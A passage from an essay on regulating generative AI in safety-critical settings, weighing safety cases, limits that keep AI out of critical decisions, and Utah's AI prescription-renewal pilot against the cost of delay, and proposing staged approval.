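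Lee, Zhu and colleagues object that traditional safety arguments depend on precise specifications and predictable behaviour, whereas developers discover much of what a generative model can do only after training it. Defenders of the existing rules can reply that many requirements apply to the product around the model. Limiting the drug list and recording every version, for example, remain useful however unpredictable the model is. This reply works well for the renewal assistant but less well for a driving model that controls the whole car.

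### Safety cases

Lee, Zhu and colleagues propose that developers write safety cases that combine test results, expert judgement, field data and other evidence, and update them when the model changes. *Alignment Plausibility* gives the example of a fictional therapy chatbot, TheraGPT. In its safety case, the developers would argue that they chose appropriate values for it, trained it to follow them and arranged adequate oversight. The paper argues that all three claims are necessary and that together they are sufficient.

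One objection is that a maker can write a persuasive argument without good evidence. A plausible account of TheraGPT's training doesn't show how often it gives dangerous advice. Similarly, regulators don't approve a drug just because its mechanism makes biological sense. The reply is that tests can't cover every conversation, so regulators also need some reason to expect similar behaviour in untested ones. *Alignment Plausibility* adds that the standard for a sufficient argument should rise as the science improves.

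A safety case is a good place to combine a measured rate with the results of a search, but it should show which numbers came from tests and which from judgement. In the renewal case, it would report 1 in 1,000 as measured and 1 in 100,000 as conditional. An independent reviewer should also try to disprove the argument, much as adversarial testers try to disprove a claim of security.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues also discuss arguments that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. These arguments are useful when nobody can define a correct answer. But the existing service may never have had to show that it was safe, so matching it might mean repeating its mistakes.

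### Keeping generative AI out of critical functions

Some developers and regulators would limit generative AI to tasks in which a person or another system makes the dangerous decision. Kairós Aeroespacial's system helps flight crews compare their options, and the company told Ryan's readers that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Legion's AI may not issue new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances, benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. The Utah Medical Licensing Board went further and wanted Doctronic's pilot program suspended.

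Such limits may fail if people stop checking the AI's advice, because the advice then becomes a decision in practice, as might happen with the maintenance assistant. The limits work better when something enforces them without depending on anyone's attention. For example, ordinary code could block Legion's AI from issuing a benzodiazepine prescription.

Another objection is that generative AI may perform some critical functions better than people do. Supporters of a limit can reply that regulators could lift it for a particular function once shadow operation and supervised use had produced enough evidence. Until then, excluding generative AI is the safest choice where one wrong answer could cause a catastrophe that no independent protection could stop.

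### The cost of delay

Strict rules can also cause harm by keeping useful products from people who need them. Supporters of Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot emphasise lower costs and easier access to medicines. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot also says the programme builds trust. Existing law didn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

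If Utah required 300,000 prescription renewals without a failure before approval, Doctronic would need at least 375 years at its 2026 pace. Such a requirement would effectively ban a small service. It would also hurt people who run out of blood-pressure medicine while waiting for a doctor.

The medical board responds that refills require a physician's authorisation for a reason, and that medical professionals should review such programmes before they start. The Utah Department of Commerce replies that each agreement is a controlled test of whether a company can use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief from the rules. But a test needs to measure benefits as well as harms, so Utah would need to know how many patients avoided a gap in treatment because of the AI, not just how many renewals it completed.

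Staged approval could reduce the delay without assuming that the product is safe. After 3,000 clean reviewed renewals, the regulator might allow 10,000 more, with random audits and a physician reviewing the riskiest cases. If the limit is 1 severe error in 1,000 renewals, the regulator should plan for up to ten on average in that stage, before counting the effect of the checker. If that is too many, the stage should be smaller, or more physicians should review cases before patients receive the drug. The regulator could allow more use as evidence grows and return to the earlier stage if the company replaces the model.
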